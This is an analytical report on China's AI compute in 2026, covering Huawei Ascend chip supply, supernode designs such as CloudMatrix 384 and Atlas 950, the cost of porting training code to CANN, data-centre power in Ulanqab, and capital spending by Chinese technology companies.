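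Huawei does not publish how it divides its output among customers in China, but besides taking deposits it seems to give some of them a quota. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in July 2026 that the lab had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, according to a leaked transcript discussed in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026). DeepSeek now plans to install ten times as many chips, 160,000 950DTs, in Inner Mongolia. That is half of all the 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, so DeepSeek will probably receive many of them in 2027 or later.

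Platform companies such as ByteDance and Tencent also compete for chips with state-funded data centres, which have fewer alternatives because they reportedly have to use domestic ones. Huawei has fewer Ascend chips to sell because it needs some for its own cloud and has committed tens of thousands to outside developers to improve its software.

Other designers add to the supply, but on a smaller scale. Cunningham puts Cambricon's 2025 shipments at about 142,000 accelerators, less than a fifth of Huawei's. These designers also need HBM, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei takes 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65% in 2028. That would leave a quarter for Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba in 2026. TrendForce reports that HBM on the grey market costs several times what buyers outside China pay.

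The shortage also affects what companies can do with the chips they get. Half of Huawei's 2026 output is 950PRs, which suit ByteDance's video recommendations and reading long prompts (prefill). Huawei is making less than half as many 950DTs, which are better for training and for writing answers (decode). A company that still has Nvidia H20s could use their faster memory for decode and leave prefill to the 950PRs, but its engineers would have to make the two kinds of chip work together on every request. A company without H20s would have to wait for 950DTs or accept slower answers.

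## Joining weaker chips into one training system

Chinese companies try to make up for slower chips by joining more of them into supernodes. Adding up the chips' speeds overestimates how fast they can train a model together, because they do less arithmetic while they exchange data.

### What travels between the chips

Training repeats one step many thousands of times. In each step, the chips process a batch of text, measure the errors in the model's predictions and calculate a correction for every parameter. The next step starts from the corrected model, so every chip must wait for the corrections. Communication between chips takes 30% to 45% of training time, according to earlier measurements cited in *StrataCL* (Hu, Qin and colleagues, 2026), and can exceed 50% when chips get faster but their links do not.

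Developers split the work in four ways and usually combine several of them.

Data parallelism gives each group of chips a full copy of the model and different training text. At the end of each step, the groups average their corrections to the model. If a chip holds 5 billion parameters, its corrections total 10 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and with a common averaging method the chip sends about twice that. Sending 20 gigabytes takes 0.4 seconds over a link of 50 gigabytes per second (GB/s), or 0.05 seconds at 400 GB/s.

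Pipeline parallelism splits the model by layers. The first group of chips holds the first layers and passes their output to the second group, and error signals later return the other way. If a layer's output is 7,000 numbers per token, only 14 kilobytes per token cross each boundary. The main cost is idle time, because the last group has nothing to do until the first piece of text reaches it:

idle share = (groups − 1) ÷ (pieces + groups − 1)

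With eight groups and a batch cut into 32 pieces, each group is idle for 7 of every 39 turns, or 18% of the time.

Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic within a layer. Each chip calculates part of the result, and the chips have to combine the parts before they can continue. In a common design, they do this twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass, so a model with 60 layers needs 240 exchanges for each piece of text.

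Expert parallelism suits models built as a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains many small networks and each token uses only a few. Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE has 256 experts per layer and uses eight for each token. If the experts are on different chips, each token's 14 kilobytes of data may have to go to eight chips and back in every such layer. A chip with a frequently used expert also gets more work than the others.

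Ordinary clusters can carry the traffic from data and pipeline parallelism between servers, as Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*. Traffic from tensor and expert parallelism is more frequent and more sensitive to delay, so developers often keep it inside one server, which typically has eight chips. A supernode raises that limit to dozens or thousands of chips. This matters more for weaker chips because developers need more of them to compute a layer in the same time.

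### From peak speed to useful speed

A cluster's speed in training is the product of four numbers:

useful speed = number of chips × peak speed × MFU × share of time the cluster makes progress

MFU, or model FLOPs utilisation, is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that is used for the model's own calculations. The last term covers time lost to faults, restarts and redoing work done since the model was last saved.

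Suppose a company has 10,000 chips with the Ascend 910C's peak speed of 752 trillion 16-bit operations per second. In each training step, the chips calculate for eight seconds at half their peak speed and then exchange data for two. Their model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) is 50% × 8 ÷ 10, or 40%. If each chip causes one interruption every 50,000 hours, the cluster stops every five hours on average. With 15 minutes lost to each interruption, it makes progress 95% of the time.

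The company then adds 30,000 identical chips and keeps the batch the same size. The calculation now takes two seconds, but the exchange still takes two, because each chip sends as many corrections as before. Interruptions come every 75 minutes.

| | 10,000 chips | 40,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Total peak speed | 7.5 exaflops | 30.1 exaflops |
| MFU | 40% | 25% |
| Share of time making progress | 95% | 80% |
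| Useful speed | 2.9 exaflops | 6.0 exaflops |

Four times as many chips give only 2.1 times the speed. A larger batch would help, because the chips would calculate for longer between exchanges, but beyond some size the extra text improves the model very little. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each four times as fast, would do better, at 7.1 exaflops, because it would have fewer faults. With the same links, though, those chips would also spend half of each step exchanging data, so they would need faster links too.

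### Inside Huawei's CloudMatrix 384

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910C chips. Zuo and colleagues, most of them Huawei engineers, describe its construction. Each server contains eight Ascend chips, four of Huawei's Kunpeng processors and seven switch chips. Forty-eight servers fill 12 racks, and another four racks hold a second tier of switches.

Each server has seven switch chips with 16 links each to the second tier, which makes 112 links per server and 5,376 in all. The second tier has exactly 5,376 ports, so its links can carry as much data out of a server as the chips can exchange inside it. This design, called non-blocking, should keep the network from becoming a bottleneck when all the chips send at once.

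The machine has three networks. The fastest, Unified Bus, connects the chips within a supernode, a second connects supernodes to each other, and a third connects them to storage and the rest of the data centre. Each chip can send roughly 350 to 400 GB/s over Unified Bus but only 50 GB/s to other supernodes. A company training on several supernodes would therefore try to keep the traffic from tensor and expert parallelism within each supernode.

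Copper cables can carry such fast signals only short distances, so Huawei joins the racks with optical fibre. In *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) count 6,912 optical transceivers, the devices that convert electrical signals to light and back. That is 18 for every accelerator, and each uses power and can fail. They report no copper links, whereas Epoch AI describes copper within racks and fibre between them.

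Huawei's engineers report that bandwidth is less than 3% lower between servers than within one, and that the extra delay is under a microsecond. Hu and colleagues, several of whom also work at Huawei, measured a larger difference. Transfers between two chips ran at 170 GB/s within a server and 150 GB/s between servers, a drop of 12%, and the delay rose from 0.7 to 2.1 microseconds. The two papers may have measured different things, but even 150 GB/s is several times what an ordinary cluster network provides.

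Using those links also takes computing power away from the model. Each 910C has two dies with 48 vector cores each. Hu and colleagues found that 24 of a die's 48 cores had to move data to reach 95% of the links' peak bandwidth. When they trained DeepSeek V3.2 on 512 dies, Huawei's standard communication library slowed the calculations running alongside it by 25%. A version that skips unnecessary copying reduced the slowdown to 13%. Their own library made language-model training up to 1.4 times as fast on the same hardware, so Huawei's software was still wasting much of the machine's speed in 2026.

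### CloudMatrix and Nvidia's 72-chip rack

Nvidia's closest product to Huawei's CloudMatrix cluster in 2025 was the GB200 NVL72, which joins 72 Blackwell chips in one rack. The speed, memory and power figures below come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, which uses SemiAnalysis's estimates.

| | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 |
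|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 72 | 384 |
| Racks | 1 | 16 |
| Peak 16-bit speed | 180 petaflops | 300 petaflops |
| Memory | 13.8 TB | 49.2 TB |
| Memory bandwidth | 576 TB/s | 1,229 TB/s |
| Power | 145 kW | 559 kW |
| Power per trillion operations per second | 0.81 W | 1.87 W |

Huawei's CloudMatrix system uses 5.3 times as many chips as Nvidia's to reach 1.7 times the speed, and needs 2.3 times as much energy for the same calculation. A training run of 10²⁵ operations at a model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) of 40% would take about 13 gigawatt-hours on CloudMatrix machines and 5.6 on Nvidia's. Patel and colleagues report a slightly larger efficiency gap, but think China can accept the higher energy use because it has plenty of electricity and too few chips.

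Comparing a single CloudMatrix with a single Nvidia rack favours Huawei, since a buyer can also connect several Nvidia racks. Five racks have 360 chips and a peak speed of 900 petaflops, three times that of a CloudMatrix. But each Nvidia chip can send 900 GB/s within its rack and, by the same estimates, only 50 GB/s outside it. CloudMatrix's advantage is that a developer can spread tensor-parallel and expert-parallel traffic over 384 chips before having to use the slower network.

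### The Atlas 950 and its successor

In September 2025 Huawei announced a much larger supernode, the Atlas 950, with 8,192 chips. It was due in the fourth quarter of 2026, with 128 computing racks on about 1,000 square metres, according to TahawulTech's *Huawei details Global AI Computing Roadmap*. Its rated speed of 8 exaflops at 8 bits is equivalent to that of about 4,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or 22 of Nvidia's GB200 racks.

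Huawei had to give up the non-blocking network at 8,192 chips. Epoch AI describes a design that connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group of 1,024 chips, and eight groups in the full machine. Huawei says each chip can send data into the network at 1 TB/s, but data for a distant chip may pass through several shared links and arrive much more slowly. Huawei has not published the bandwidth between the two halves of the machine, which would help show how well all the chips could work on one model.

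In July 2026, Huawei showed a smaller version with 1,024 chips and a speed of 1 exaflop, as 董 (2026) reports in *华为全联接大会*. It also worked with DeepSeek on a 128-chip supernode.

At Huawei's September conference, rotating chairman David Wang announced that customers had deployed more than 1,000 supernodes. 董 takes these to be Ascend 950 machines, but 黄 (2026), in *首个采用NPO的昇腾960超节点来了！华为新款AI芯片将提前推出*, and TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) say the figure refers to 910C machines. The 910C is more likely, given how many chips Huawei makes. A thousand 910C-based CloudMatrix 384s would need 384,000 chips, and Huawei made about 800,000 Ascends in 2025. A thousand 1,024-chip Ascend 950 machines would need almost all the 950s that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

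Wang also argued that supernodes would greatly improve training. In a Huawei simulation of two 100,000-chip clusters, the one made of supernodes with about 4,000 chips each had 2.75 times the MFU of the one made of eight-chip servers. Wang said communication takes up more than 40% of training time in ordinary clusters, but eliminating a 40% share would make training only 1.67 times as fast. For a 2.75-fold gain, communication would have to take up 64% of the time, or the supernodes would have to save time in other ways, such as by shortening the idle periods in a pipeline. Huawei has not yet supported the claim with measurements from a real cluster.

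Huawei's next machine is smaller than planned. Its 2025 roadmap had an Atlas 960 with 15,488 chips and 30 exaflops, but the Atlas 960E it launched has at most 4,096 chips and 8 exaflops. That matches the computing power of the full Atlas 950 with half as many chips. Huawei also moved the optical parts closer to the chips. According to Huawei's *Huawei Launches the World's First NPO-based SuperPoD* (2026), 5,500 of the new parts replace 48,000 conventional modules, cut power use by more than 550 kilowatts and double the time the machine runs without a fault. The air-cooled version is due in the third quarter of 2027 and the liquid-cooled one in the fourth.

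### Alibaba's and Baidu's supernodes

Alibaba and Baidu build smaller supernodes, and the evidence about these systems comes mainly from the companies' launch announcements. In September 2025, Alibaba presented its Panjiu AL128, which has 128 accelerators in one rack. Alibaba claimed 50% better inference performance than a conventional design with the same computing power.

The Zhenwu M890 supernode, which Alibaba Cloud has rented out since July 2026, also has 128 chips, with a total of about 18,400 GB of memory. That is enough to hold seven copies of Qwen3.8-Max at 8 bits per parameter, not counting the memory needed for users' requests. Training the same model would take at least three supernodes, so it would also depend on the slower network between them. Alibaba has published much less about its machines' performance than Huawei has about CloudMatrix.

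Baidu introduced a supernode with 64 Kunlun chips in one rack in April 2025. That November it announced the Tianchi 256, with 256 of its P800 chips, for the first half of 2026 and a 512-chip version for the second half. Baidu said that one 512-chip machine could train a model with a trillion parameters. At 16 bytes per parameter, each chip would have to hold about 31 GB, which is plausible, but training could still take far too long to be practical.

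### CUDA, CANN and the work of porting

Most AI developers write their models in PyTorch, a programming framework that hands the calculations to the chip maker's own software. On Nvidia chips that software is CUDA, which includes libraries of operators that Nvidia has already tuned and tools for writing new ones. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, has a similar structure, with a driver that controls the chip, a runtime that schedules its work, and libraries that supply operators and communication between chips. CANN also analyses the model as a whole and merges operators where that saves time.

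Zuo and colleagues describe moving existing code to CANN as "almost friction-free". This may be true of a model that uses only standard operators, since Huawei supplies a PyTorch adapter for them. Leading labs write many of their own operators, and for those the work has several parts:

- Engineers rewrite each custom operator for the Ascend's separate matrix and vector cores, and plan how data moves between the main memory and the small buffers beside the cores.
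- They choose a new way to split the model, because memory sizes and link speeds differ from Nvidia's.
- They may have to change the number format. The 910C supports 8-bit integers but not the 8-bit floating-point numbers that some developers use for training on Nvidia chips. The Ascend 950 supports both.
- They compare the results with those from Nvidia chips over long runs, because small rounding differences can build up over thousands of steps.

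General AI models have struggled to program for Ascend because it is unfamiliar. In tests for *AscendKernelGen* (2026), the success rate for compiling complex Ascend operators started at 0%. After special training, the model's code compiled within ten attempts 95.5% of the time, but only 64% of the operators worked correctly. DeepSeek's attempt to train its R2 model on Ascend chips is better evidence of the difficulty. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

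Chinese chipmakers have since opened much of their software to outside programmers. Huawei set out a timetable in 2025 for releasing CANN's operators and then its core components, and now describes the whole system as open source. T-Head released its Zhenwu tools in July 2026. An outside lab can now find and fix some faults itself instead of waiting for the chipmaker. Huawei reports more than 5,200 active CANN developers a month and over 40 models trained with CANN from the start, but the number of models doesn't indicate their size.

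DeepSeek's release of 30 September 2026 fills some of the gaps in CANN. Its main part is TileLang, a programming language that is easier to use than Huawei's low-level Ascend C. 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek开源昇腾基础组件* (2026) lists five other components:

| Component | What it does |
|---|---|
| DeepGEMM | Multiplies matrices |
| DeepEP | Sends data between chips, including expert traffic |
| TileKernels | Supplies routine vector and memory operators |
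| FlashMLA | Runs sparse attention on long texts |
| DeepSelect | Picks out the data that later calculations need |

According to 龙's *对标英伟达CUDA！DeepSeek开源昇腾版“AI工具箱”，性能接近硬件上限*, DeepSeek says every TileLang operator it uses in training now has a fast Ascend version. This removes one of the main obstacles to training on Ascend. A full training run also needs thousands of chips to stay synchronised for weeks, and tests of individual operators cannot show whether they will.

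The evidence for inference is stronger. In early December DeepSeek published the code it uses to serve its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). On a 128-chip machine with live users, half of the answers began within 277 milliseconds, and each user received about 138 tokens a second, as 连 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码*. The average prompt was about 98,000 tokens long, but DeepSeek had already processed 97.2% of the input and stored the results, according to 科技日报's *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026). The chips therefore processed fewer than 3,000 new tokens for a typical request. In the same article, the researcher Zhong Xinlong points out that inference is easier to tune for a particular chip than training, because the model's parameters stay fixed.

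### Why a training run rarely mixes makers

A company with several makes of chip could in principle use them all to train one model. Suppose it has 1,000 fast chips and 1,000 that are half as fast. If every chip gets the same amount of work, the fast ones are idle half the time, and all 2,000 together are no faster than the 1,000 fast chips alone. Giving the fast chips twice as much work as the slow ones could raise the overall speed by 50%, but engineers would have to adjust the split whenever the model or the batch changed.

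Nvidia's NVLink and Huawei's Unified Bus do not connect directly, and each company's communication library is designed for its own chips. Data passing between Nvidia and Huawei chips would have to use an ordinary network, which is too slow for most tensor-parallel and expert-parallel traffic. Different makes may also round numbers differently, which gives engineers more possible causes to check when a run goes wrong.

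Reinforcement learning is easier to divide between different makes of chip. One group of chips can generate answers, which is a form of inference, while another group updates the model. The groups exchange only finished answers and updated parameters, so a company could generate answers on domestic chips and keep its Nvidia chips for updating the model.

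## Buildings, electricity and the cost of compute

China has room and electricity for more AI chips than it has. Its data centres have a total capacity of more than 24 gigawatts (GW), according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), a September SemiAnalysis report based on a count of more than 1,000 individual facilities. That is less than half of the 56 GW SemiAnalysis expects the United States to have at the end of 2026, but more than Europe, the Middle East and Africa have combined. The Chinese total includes halls of ordinary servers but excludes about 20 GW of projects with delivery dates and 30 GW that companies have only announced. Other published estimates of Chinese capacity differ by a factor of 15.

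### Owners, landlords and tenants

A company that builds its own data centre pays for the land, building, power connection and cooling before it earns anything from the site. If it leases one, the landlord pays for these, and the company supplies the servers and pays rent. Leasing leaves more money for chips, but the rent includes the landlord's profit, and the tenant usually owes rent even if the chips arrive late.

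ByteDance rents nearly all of its data centre space. By SemiAnalysis's count, it occupies about a fifth of China's completed capacity, or roughly 5 GW, which makes it the most important customer for the country's wholesale landlords. Wholesale landlords lease whole halls or buildings to a single tenant, while retail landlords lease a few racks each to many customers.

GDS and VNET are the best-known wholesale landlords because their shares are listed in the United States. They signed 1.3 GW of wholesale orders in the first half of 2026, but Everlyn and colleagues found that they had won barely a third of ByteDance's and Alibaba's orders since the start of 2024. Many other landlords are private and publish little. One of them, Chindata, gets most of its revenue from ByteDance, according to *Mapping China's inland data centers*, a Sinocities newsletter post that uses 2024 data.

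The state telecom carriers (China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom) held most of the market in the 2010s and still own about a third of national capacity. A platform company that works with a carrier, as Alibaba does in Shaoguan, may have fewer chips to choose from because of Beijing's reported rule on state-funded sites.

### The policy of moving data centres west

Chinese companies used to put most data centres near Beijing, Shanghai and the cities of the south-east coast, close to their customers, although land and power there are expensive. In 2022 the government launched a policy, "Eastern Data, Western Compute", to move more of the work inland. It designated eight hubs containing ten clusters of data centres. Some are remote, such as those in Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou. Others, such as Shaoguan (north of Guangzhou) and Wuhu (in Anhui province), serve a nearby eastern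 region.

The policy works mainly by making some places easier to build in. Local governments prepare industrial parks, and power companies add substations, wind farms and solar farms. Companies then choose among the clusters, though several had moved before the policy existed. Alibaba opened a large site in Zhangbei, north-west of Beijing, in 2016, and Guizhou had been attracting data centres since 2013.

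At first, remote sites mostly stored data and backups. They also suit AI training, because the chips exchange huge amounts of data with each other but little with the outside world. Inference needs a connection to users, but distance adds little to their wait, because a chatbot takes much longer to start its answer than the signal takes to cross the country.

Planners originally expected about 400 billion yuan of investment in the clusters. By 2024 companies had announced projects worth almost three-quarters of that, though construction had not started on some of them. China's state planning agency now cites an estimate of 4 trillion yuan in new direct investment in the national computing network between 2026 and 2030, according to Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026). The new estimate may cover more kinds of project, so expected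 investment has not necessarily grown tenfold.

### Ulanqab

Companies build inland because electricity is cheaper there. In Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia about 350 kilometres from Beijing, it costs about 0.35 yuan (5.2 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, compared with more than 0.6 yuan in most of the east, according to 赛格大道's *当乌兰察布遇见DeepSeek* (2026), an August article on the technology site Huxiu. An employee of the cloud company UCloud told the Global Times that it pays about 0.32 yuan (Zhang, *Once known for grasslands and volcanoes, Ulanqab is emerging*, 2026). A site that draws 1 GW all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, so paying 0.25 yuan less for each saves about 2.2 billion yuan.

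Sites need less electricity because the average temperature is 4.3°C and outside air can cool the servers for nearly ten months of the year. Local rules forbid data centres from using groundwater for cooling. The data centres used 1.54 million cubic metres of water in 2025, or 0.33% of the city's consumption, according to Xinhua's *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub* (2026).

Huawei signed up to build in Ulanqab in 2013, but for the next decade the city attracted mainly storage and backup, despite its cold climate. 赛格大道 attributes the recent boom to the electricity grid. Western Inner Mongolia's grid company belongs to the region and is separate from the national State Grid. When a data centre buys power directly from a wind farm, the grid company loses income, and the regional government can decide that the new industry is worth the loss. Elsewhere, a local government has to persuade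 a national company to accept it. The article estimates that direct supply would save a 1 GW site nearly 500 million yuan a year. That is about 0.06 yuan per kilowatt-hour, so the lower regional price matters much more. The grid may have affected how quickly projects were approved more than it affected their costs.

Centrin Data already has such a direct supply. A 16-kilometre line connects its data centre to 300 megawatts of wind and solar capacity. The company expects to use 848 million kilowatt-hours a year from this supply, an average of only 97 megawatts. Its 45 megawatts of storage cannot cover a long calm spell, so the site also needs the public grid.

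The delay on the connection to Beijing is under five milliseconds. That helps with financial trading or cloud gaming but makes almost no difference to a chatbot, because DeepSeek's Ascend machines typically take 277 milliseconds to begin an answer. The two-hour train journey may matter more, because engineers from Beijing can reach a faulty cluster the same day.

Three companies have plans for very large sites:

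| Company | Planned capacity | Timing | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 5–6 GW | Delivery by early 2028 | Chinese press report on a September 2026 plan |
| Envision, a green-energy company | 2 GW | Campus opened in August 2026 | Company announcement |
| DeepSeek | About 1 GW | First part in late 2027 or early 2028 | Press report with unnamed sources |

*张一鸣2800亿重仓* (虎嗅网, 2026) describes a ByteDance plan that would add about as much capacity in one city as the company now occupies in all of China. The brokerage Soochow Securities estimates the upfront cost of an AI data centre at about 160 billion yuan per gigawatt, so the whole plan would cost 800 to 960 billion yuan.

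Envision says its campus can run a million chips at a combined speed of at least a million petaflops. That works out at two kilowatts and one petaflop per chip, about the 8-bit speed of an Ascend 950. In China Daily's *Ulaanqab seen as hub for mega AI data centers* (2026), an Envision manager said the campus could house the large clusters with which Chinese chipmakers are seeking a breakthrough. But a million chips would be two-thirds of the Ascends that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so Envision's figures are for the capacity of the finished campus.

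DeepSeek's 1 GW is also uncertain. In August, China Daily's sources said that the lab was renting a limited amount of equipment from local providers and had discussed a site with the local government, but that neither side had committed to it. The later report of 160,000 Ascend chips at a data centre under construction suggests that the plan has since advanced. At two kilowatts each, those chips need 0.32 GW, about a third of the reported capacity. The total for the three plans may also count some buildings twice, since ByteDance could rent space from Envision.

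Electricity could become scarce even in Ulanqab. The city's computing industry used 4.3 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, and officials expect 9 billion in 2026, which is an average load of about 1 GW. A local official told Xinhua that the surrounding area has room for another 10 GW of wind and solar farms, which could generate more than 30 billion kilowatt-hours a year and cover future growth. If ByteDance built 5 GW and used 70% of it on average, it alone would consume almost 31 billion kilowatt-hours a year.

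### Empty racks during a shortage

Developers have built 720,000 server racks in Ulanqab's high-tech zone, but only 460,000 are in operation, according to local authorities quoted by Zhang. More than a third are idle, and 22 more computing projects are under construction in the city. Everlyn and colleagues report high vacancy across China and fierce price competition between developers, but also a shortage of AI capacity.

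Much of the empty space is unsuitable for accelerators. China's data-centre industry grew by renting racks to many small customers, and an older rack may supply about five kilowatts. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 needs 559 kilowatts for its 16 racks, or about 35 per rack. An older hall with 1,000 racks has 5,000 kilowatts, enough for eight CloudMatrix machines, which would fill 128 racks and leave the rest of the floor empty. The landlord would also have to rewire the hall, install stronger cooling and check that the floor could bear the weight. An AI company may prefer a new building, especially when construction takes less than a year.

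Vacancy in newer sites has other causes. A landlord may finish a building months before the tenant's servers arrive, and a tenant waiting for Huawei to deliver can leave its hall unused for longer. Local governments and developers also built for expected demand that went to other cities. Empty racks in the wrong place or without a fast enough network do not help a company that needs 100 megawatts on one campus.

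Rack counts are also misleading because Chinese statistics often use a "standard rack" of 2.5 kilowatts, whatever the size of the real one. By that measure, a CloudMatrix counts as 224 racks, and Ulanqab's 720,000 racks come to 1.8 GW. The 460,000 in operation would draw up to 1.15 GW, close to the average load implied by the city's expected electricity use. The idle racks would account for about 0.65 GW, which is small compared with ByteDance's reported plan.

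### What a unit of compute costs

Epoch AI compares Huawei's Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's B300 by dividing each chip's speed by its price. Huawei has not published a price for the 950DT, so Epoch AI assumes $20,000. It puts the B300 at roughly $40,000. At 4-bit precision, the Ascend performs 2,000 trillion operations per second (TFLOPS) and the B300 13,500:

- Ascend 950DT: 2,000 ÷ 20,000 = 0.10 TFLOPS per dollar
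- Nvidia B300: 13,500 ÷ 40,000 = 0.34 TFLOPS per dollar

The Nvidia chip therefore gives 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. However, the Ascend reads its memory at 4 terabytes per second and the B300 at 8, so both provide 0.2 gigabytes per second for each dollar. The two chips could cost about the same for the same amount of decode, where memory speed is usually the limit, but Huawei's disadvantage is large for training and prefill.

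Huawei's position looks better if the chips are compared at 8 bits instead of 4, because Nvidia designed the B300 to be especially fast at 4 bits and rates it at about 4,500 TFLOPS at 8 bits. It also looks better if the comparison uses Huawei's 950PR instead of the 950DT, because the 950PR has the same logic die but reportedly costs only about 50,000 yuan ($7,500).

| | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 |
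|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $7,500 (press report) | $20,000 (assumed) | $40,000 (approximate) |
| 4-bit TFLOPS per dollar | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| 8-bit TFLOPS per dollar | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar (GB/s) | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

At these prices, the 950PR gives slightly more 8-bit arithmetic per dollar than the B300. Either scarce high-bandwidth memory makes up most of the 950DT's price, or the $20,000 figure is too high. Comparing rated speeds also favours Huawei, because Nvidia's software usually reaches a larger share of a chip's peak speed in real work. A company in China cannot legally buy the B300, so the comparison shows Chinese companies' cost disadvantage against American competitors more than a choice open to Alibaba or Tencent.

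Electricity changes the comparison only slightly. Suppose a 950DT uses two kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, and runs for five years at Ulanqab's electricity price. It would use 87,600 kilowatt-hours, costing about $4,600, or 23% of the chip's assumed price. Over the same period, a B300 using 2.5 kilowatts at an American price of 9 cents per kilowatt-hour would need about $9,900 of electricity. Including electricity, each TFLOPS of 4-bit speed costs $12.30 on the Ascend and $3.70 on the B300, which lowers the ratio from 3.4 to 3.3. With free electricity in Ulanqab, the ratio would still be 2.7.

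Networking adds to Huawei's costs because CloudMatrix uses 18 optical transceivers for every accelerator. At an assumed $200 each, they would add $3,600 per chip, which would cancel most of the savings even if electricity were free. Nvidia connects the chips within a rack with copper cable, so it needs far fewer optical parts there, although its switches also cost money. Huawei's newer Atlas 960E also needs far fewer transceivers, so this disadvantage may shrink in 2027.

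### Cheaper power for domestic chips

In November 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed people, reported that local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia had increased subsidies that cut the electricity bills of some large data centres by up to half. Data centres with foreign chips did not qualify. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had complained about the cost of running domestic chips, which needed 30% to 50% more electricity than Nvidia's H20 to produce the same number of tokens.

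Halving the electricity price would more than make up for domestic chips using 30% to 50% more electricity than H20s. If a site with H20s pays 100 yuan for electricity, one with domestic chips would pay 130 to 150 yuan at the same price, or 65 to 75 yuan at half price. A discount of 23% to 33% would make the bills equal.

The subsidy is small relative to the price of the chips. Halving Ulanqab's electricity price would save about $2,300 per 950DT over five years, or 11% of the assumed purchase price. The 0.35 yuan that officials advertise may also already include a discount, in which case companies could not get it halved again. The subsidy may still affect decisions about inference, where Huawei's and Nvidia's costs are closer.

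### What the companies spend

In the second quarter of 2026, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent $20 billion on capital equipment, more than twice as much as a year earlier. Everlyn and colleagues found that all three had negative free cash flow for the first time on record, meaning their operations brought in less cash than they spent on investment. Alibaba accounted for about half the spending. Its capital expenditure rose 75% and its profit fell 76% (TechNode, *Alibaba’s AI spending lifts capex 75% as quarterly profit falls 76%*, 2026).

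The third quarter was similar in total, at about $21 billion, but Tencent had overtaken Alibaba. All three again had negative free cash flow.

| Company | Period | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Third quarter of 2026 | $7.5 billion | −34.5 billion yuan |
| Tencent | Third quarter of 2026 | $12.1 billion | −69.1 billion yuan |
| Baidu | Third quarter of 2026 | $1.1 billion | −4.7 billion yuan |
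| ByteDance | All of 2026 | Up to $70 billion, under discussion | Not public |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta | All of 2026 | About $725 billion together | Not compared here |

Alibaba attributed part of the increase in its capital spending to higher component prices, which add no computing power, and part to ordinary processors for AI agents (东方财富网, *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元*, 2026). It expects its cash flow to turn positive only in the second half of 2028 (饶, *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*, 2026). In August it raised HK$80 billion by selling new shares, mainly to invest in AI infrastructure.

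Capital expenditure can also understate what a company pays for compute. In the third quarter, Tencent made advance payments for computing power and recorded them as operating costs in its cash flow. Its free cash flow was negative 69.1 billion yuan, but would have been positive 16.9 billion without these payments, according to 钛媒体's *腾讯控股：第三季度录得负自由现金流691亿元，资本开支付款651亿元* (2026). The payments therefore came to about 86 billion yuan, more than Tencent's capital expenditure of 81.4 billion. Tencent did not say how much of this went to domestic suppliers.

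Baidu earns lower margins from renting out compute than from advertising, because every extra unit of compute requires more chips, space and electricity (凤凰网财经, *百度三季度收入持平利润大降*, 2026). Baidu's revenue from renting out AI chips nearly tripled in a year, while the gross margin of its main business fell from 47.3% to 39.4%.

ByteDance spends the most, and its spending is the hardest to verify. In May it planned to spend just over 200 billion yuan ($30 billion) in 2026. By September it was discussing up to $70 billion, and perhaps $100 billion in 2027, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in 丁's *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？* (2026). The budget includes sites abroad, so it does not measure spending on domestic chips. Banks seem confident that ByteDance can afford it. They offered so much that the company raised a planned $20 billion loan to $29.6 billion, as TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly lines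 up a $29.6 billion syndicated loan* (2026) also reported. Its net profit in the first half of the year was still $20 billion, down by less than 10%, according to The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*.

If the three listed companies keep spending at the third-quarter rate and ByteDance spends the full $70 billion, the four Chinese companies will spend about $150 billion a year, or 21% of the four American companies' total. If ByteDance keeps to its May budget instead, the share would be 16%. A fifth of the money, if all spent on chips that do a third as much arithmetic per dollar, would buy about 6% as much computing power. The real figure for computing power is probably higher, because the Chinese companies also buy foreign chips and equipment that costs them no more than it costs the Americans.

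### Can power and speed make up for weaker chips?

Cheap electricity does little to lower the cost of compute, but an ample supply lets Chinese companies use inefficient chips on a large scale. One gigawatt can run about 500,000 Ascend 950s, which have the computing power of some 255,000 H100s. It can also run 400,000 B300s, which match about 910,000 H100s. A company limited to one gigawatt would therefore get over 70% less computing power from Ascends than from B300s. With four gigawatts and enough Ascends, it could make up the difference.

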